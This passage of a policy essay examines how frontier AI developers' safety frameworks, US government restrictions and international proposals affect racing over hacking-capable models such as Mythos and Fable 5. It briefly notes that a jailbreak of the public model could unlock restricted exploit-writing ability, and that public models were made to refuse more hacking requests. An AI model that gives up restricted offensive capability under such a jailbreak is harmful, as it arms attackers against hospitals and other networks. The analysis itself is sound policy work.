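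Their February 2026 paper suggested that AI agents might not routinely discover zero-days, but Mythos Preview was doing so by April. Faster progress in models strengthens the argument for preparing early. But their proposal also creates something worth stealing, and the researchers warn that restricted models can leak.

The hardest part of defender-first access is choosing the defenders. Commey finds that a selected group can substitute for broad access only if it covers much of the software at risk and deploys about as quickly as the wider community would. Glasswing's large software companies came closer to meeting these conditions than the volunteers who maintain open-source code did.

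Commey therefore recommends tying the restricted period to results, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered, instead of a date. A fixed six-month period for Mythos Preview would have ended in early October 2026. If the period had lasted until maintainers patched most of the flaws Anthropic reported, it would still have been in effect in November. Commey also recommends that developers reconsider the restriction whenever a foreign laboratory releases comparable weights or the cost of running a model falls sharply, because attackers may then already have an equivalent model while defenders are still waiting for access.

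## Can company commitments or laws prevent a race?

Written rules can help prevent a race if they give each developer good reason to expect the others to hold back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have written rules, but each company's rules let it do less if its rivals do less. A US law could bind all American developers, but it could not stop a company in China from publishing model weights.

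### What the companies' rules say about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added a clause on rivals' releases. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must announce the change. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

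OpenAI also takes rivals' models into account in its ordinary release decisions. An internal advisory group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions do not apply to that judgement. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The rewrite could also change the clause on rivals.

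Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a general promise to pause. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the policy had originally committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A footnote in the 2024 version made an exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

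Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay a model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or strong evidence that every close competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, Anthropic must match those competitors. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research, so neither would cover a model that was dangerous only because it could hack.

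Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models "have few mitigations", Google considers the risk added by its own release probably low. This clause includes none of OpenAI's three conditions. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

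| Developer | What brings the clause into play | What follows | If rivals' conduct is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on three conditions | Its safeguards stay |
| Anthropic | A clear lead, or strong evidence that all close competitors are safe | Anthropic must delay until it meets the standard | It may pause but has not promised to |
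| Google DeepMind | Similar public models have few safeguards | Google may count the added risk as low | Google decides case by case |

The last column matters because developers rarely know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has been careless, so uncertainty favours restraint. Anthropic's second commitment applies only once the company confirms that all its rivals have been careful, which it admits it often won't have enough information to do. In those cases, the commitment leaves the decision open.

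### Do these clauses build in a race?

Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Conditional promises can also support cooperation. In the assurance game described earlier, each developer wants to hold back if the other does, so a believable promise to match a rival's restraint gives the rival a reason to hold back.

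Such clauses also let a developer stop refusing tasks that open-weight models can already do, where refusals mostly hinder defenders.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, maintains that such specific commitments were a mistake. Even if he is right, rivals now have less reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, but they show how easily a company can amend its own rules.

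A clause's wording determines whether it can start a race or only spread one that another developer has started. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor both follow OpenAI's clause and both have protection of 8 on a scale of 10. Neither can use the clause to lower its protection first, because neither has a less careful rival. Then a third developer releases a comparable model with protection of 3. The clause now allows both to drop to just above 3, if they judge that this adds little to the overall risk. If the third developer publishes weights from which anyone can remove the refusals, the clause allows the other two to drop almost to zero, subject only to the same judgement about risk.

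One weakness of that judgement is that small increases in risk add up. If four developers each add 5% to the risk and each considers that negligible, together they add about 20%.

Moonshot's rule for releasing open weights could combine with the clauses to create a cycle of looser safeguards and stronger open models. Moonshot justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro partly on the grounds that it was less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If an American developer loosened the safeguards on its public models because of Chinese open weights, Moonshot could have grounds to publish something stronger three months later. So far this is only a possibility, because OpenAI and Anthropic made their public models refuse more hacking requests during 2026.

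Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April also did not depend on a binding promise, since the company had dropped its pledge to pause six weeks earlier. OpenAI's framework probably did affect its behaviour. It required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI paused work on Astra when the model seemed close to that level. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, tested the model and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

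Such safeguards use a lot of computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its strongest models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, so the same machines can do about a sixth less training. A developer that accepts this slowdown would like to know that its rivals are accepting it too.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish one of these frameworks and follow it. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May explaining how it complies with this law and with the European Union's code of practice. But under the Californian law, each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The state can enforce a clause on how a company responds to rivals as well as a promise of restraint.

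### The US interventions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, which the companies' rules could not do. The restrictions began with an executive order from President Trump that set up a framework for reviewing the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the process by the end of the month, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

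Thirty days is long enough to test a model but too short to give defenders much of a head start. The hospital in the CalRead example needed fifty days just to install a finished patch. Because the review was voluntary, a company that skipped it could reach the market a month before a rival that took part.

The second intervention was compulsory. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a government directive barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

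On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for a small group of network defenders and infrastructure operators. Fable 5, the version with its hacking ability blocked, stayed offline. Bringing back the more dangerous model first makes some sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted Fable's classifiers. The government lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, after its testers examined those classifiers.

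Also on 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI called this a temporary step before wider release "in the coming weeks" and did not want it to become the long-term default. Sol was on general sale by August. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release in September, the US government was again among the first testers, the kind of early review the executive order envisaged.

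#### Was the directive justified?

Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, former head of security at Facebook and an executive at the AI security company Corridor, said that almost nobody in the industry saw "any factual basis" for it. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risk beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Stamos added that if the aim was to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" (Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

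The government based its case on what Anthropic had said about the Mythos models. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", but conceded some truth in the warning. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a good enough jailbreak of the public version could in principle have given anyone the restricted ability. OpenAI made a similar argument for caution about Sol. It thought the model was better at repairing flaws than at attacking, but could not rule out unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined it with other tools.

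Stamos's comparison is convincing for the flaws the known jailbreak had revealed, which Anthropic described as simple. But it doesn't show that Chinese models could already do everything Fable 5 could do without its classifiers. In June and July, the best open-weight models were still well behind at writing exploits. A short pause to check the classifiers was therefore defensible, but a ban by nationality was a poor way to get one because it treated a hospital's security team in Canada the same as an intelligence service in China.

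The episode gave the companies only weak assurance about each other. Each could see that the government was restricting the other, but neither could predict for how long, because the administration decided case by case and had published no criteria. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline.

### What can rules do about open weights from abroad?

Export controls can slow a foreign developer, such as a Chinese company, but they can't recall model weights it has already put on the internet. Limits on selling advanced chips make it harder to train and run large models. Controls on American weights only stop those weights from leaving the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted weights that anyone could download, and the Trump administration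 announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The June directive went further by controlling who could use a hosted model.

Governments have more influence over the companies that run open-weight models for others. Most people who want to use the largest of these models have to rent them from a host. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosts, developers and users to secure the systems they control. A government could also require hosts to watch for attacks and check their customers. Such rules would hinder less capable attackers but do little against a state with its own machines. They would fail if customers could move to a host in another country. They would also benefit OpenAI commercially, since it competes with hosts that sell cheap open-weight models.

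China could control the release of Chinese weights directly, but its existing rules were not written to do that. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public inside China and are largely about content. They barely address what a foreigner may do with a downloaded model. Beijing has a reason to limit releases, because attackers can use the weights against Chinese networks. But it also has a reason to allow them, because open weights are the best replacement many Chinese defenders have for the American models they cannot use.

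Other countries without reliable access also have little reason to support an agreement against open weights unless they get something in return. They do benefit when Microsoft or Google uses a restricted model to repair its products, since the patches go to customers everywhere. But no member of Project Glasswing is likely to examine the software that runs one country's tax office or hospital records. After the June directive, even close American allies had to consider that Washington could cut off a model they relied on.

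One possible offer to foreign governments is a service like Claude Security, which would give them lists of flaws and repairs while keeping exploit-writing restricted. But they would have to show their source code to an American company, and some would refuse.

### Would developers believe that their rivals will hold back?

Several plans from late 2026 are meant to slow AI development or coordinate safety rules. Most are broader than limits on hacking models, but all can be judged by whether they would give each developer reason to expect the others to hold back.

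| Plan | Whom it would bind | Could rivals check compliance? | Reason to expect restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Developers that agree to them | Not yet; each measures itself | Weak so far |
| Amodei's proposed legislation | American frontier developers | Yes, through outside testers | Good at home, little abroad |
| Published criteria for early access | Companies that adopt them | Partly | Modest |
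| Manchester Compact | Governments that sign | Depends on the details | Weak until it has specific limits |

#### OpenAI's shared thresholds

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and cited its own pause as an example. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, points out that the proposal does not say where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

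OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a common yardstick, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model that has not yet gone through later stages of training predicts the next fragment of a text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. OpenAI usually reports its logarithm, called the loss, which it measures on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76.

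Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied in early December that the companies' scores are not comparable because each uses its own code. He warned that if an agreement capped only this first stage of training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives Kaplan's example. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Nearly all the difference came from later training.

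A developer could therefore obey the limit and still gain a lead. The measure is even less suitable for judging hacking ability, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly at writing exploits. An outside body could solve the first of Kaplan's problems by testing every model on the same secret text. OpenAI's two essays do not name such a body, while Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

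#### Amodei's legislation

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes making restraint a legal duty. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

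Such a law comes closest to solving the problem among American companies. Each would know that the others faced the same requirements, and the evaluators could notice a breach before a release made it public. Penalties would also make breaking the rules less attractive, which matters if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by racing even if it knew the others would hold back. But the waiting period applies to the use of AI to build AI, so developers that had all passed the same tests could still compete by giving more people access to hacking ability, unless the law also set conditions for release.

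The plan is much weaker against foreign competition. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges after 137 days. If American developers waited 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, a lead of that size would shrink to between 47 and 77 days. Chinese developers might slow down too, since they seem to learn partly from American models. If they didn't, each further waiting period would reduce the lead again. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races, a shrinking lead puts pressure on safety.

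#### Published criteria for early access

Criteria for early access address the release of hacking models more directly. A developer could publish who qualifies for each tier, what checks applicants undergo, and what must happen before access widens, such as patching a certain share of reported flaws. A rival could then tell a planned expansion from a loss of restraint. At present the two look much the same from outside, which is why the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes was hard to interpret.

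Companies would have to publish figures along with their criteria for access. Suppose two companies publish the same criteria, but one approves 95% of applicants and the other 40%. Either the first has better applicants or it checks them less carefully, and a rival will suspect the latter. Approval rates, numbers of banned accounts and occasional outside audits would make a company's commitment easier to believe. These measures wouldn't constrain a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it has no applicants to check.

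#### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has the advantage of including governments from the start. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. His office lists four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. The G20 includes both China and the United States, so an agreement there could cover developers that American legislation cannot.

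As described in November, though, the Compact sets out principles but doesn't limit releases. An OpenAI executive deciding whether to loosen a safeguard couldn't use it to predict what Moonshot will do next month. Incident disclosure and independent checks could become useful if governments agreed on common tests and on what a developer must do when a model fails one. A narrow first step might be for governments to warn each other before a developer in their country publishes the weights of a model that can complete attacks like those on AISI's ranges. Even a few weeks' warning would help defenders decide which patches to install first.

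### Competition law and favouritism

American and European law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, so an agreement to hold back products carries a legal risk even when the motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defense. Companies can more easily justify a shared test or a warning about an attack than an agreement on release dates. If a law requires the delay, most of the risk disappears, because each company is obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

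Government rules risk favouritism instead. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access", with no law, process or oversight. OpenAI did not name the customers that officials had approved for Sol. Anthropic, the first company to lose its models, was also suing the government after the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. There is no evidence that the dispute influenced the directive, but without published criteria Anthropic could not easily rule that out.

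Rules can also favour the companies that help write them. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large developers can afford evaluators and constant monitoring more easily than small ones, and companies that already sell approved access would gain if the law required it. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. A threshold based on a model's capabilities rather than the company's size would exempt most small developers but still cover any that built a dangerous model.

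Favouritism would also weaken the assurance that rules are supposed to provide. If developers think approval depends on political connections, they can't treat a rival's approval as evidence that its safeguards are good.
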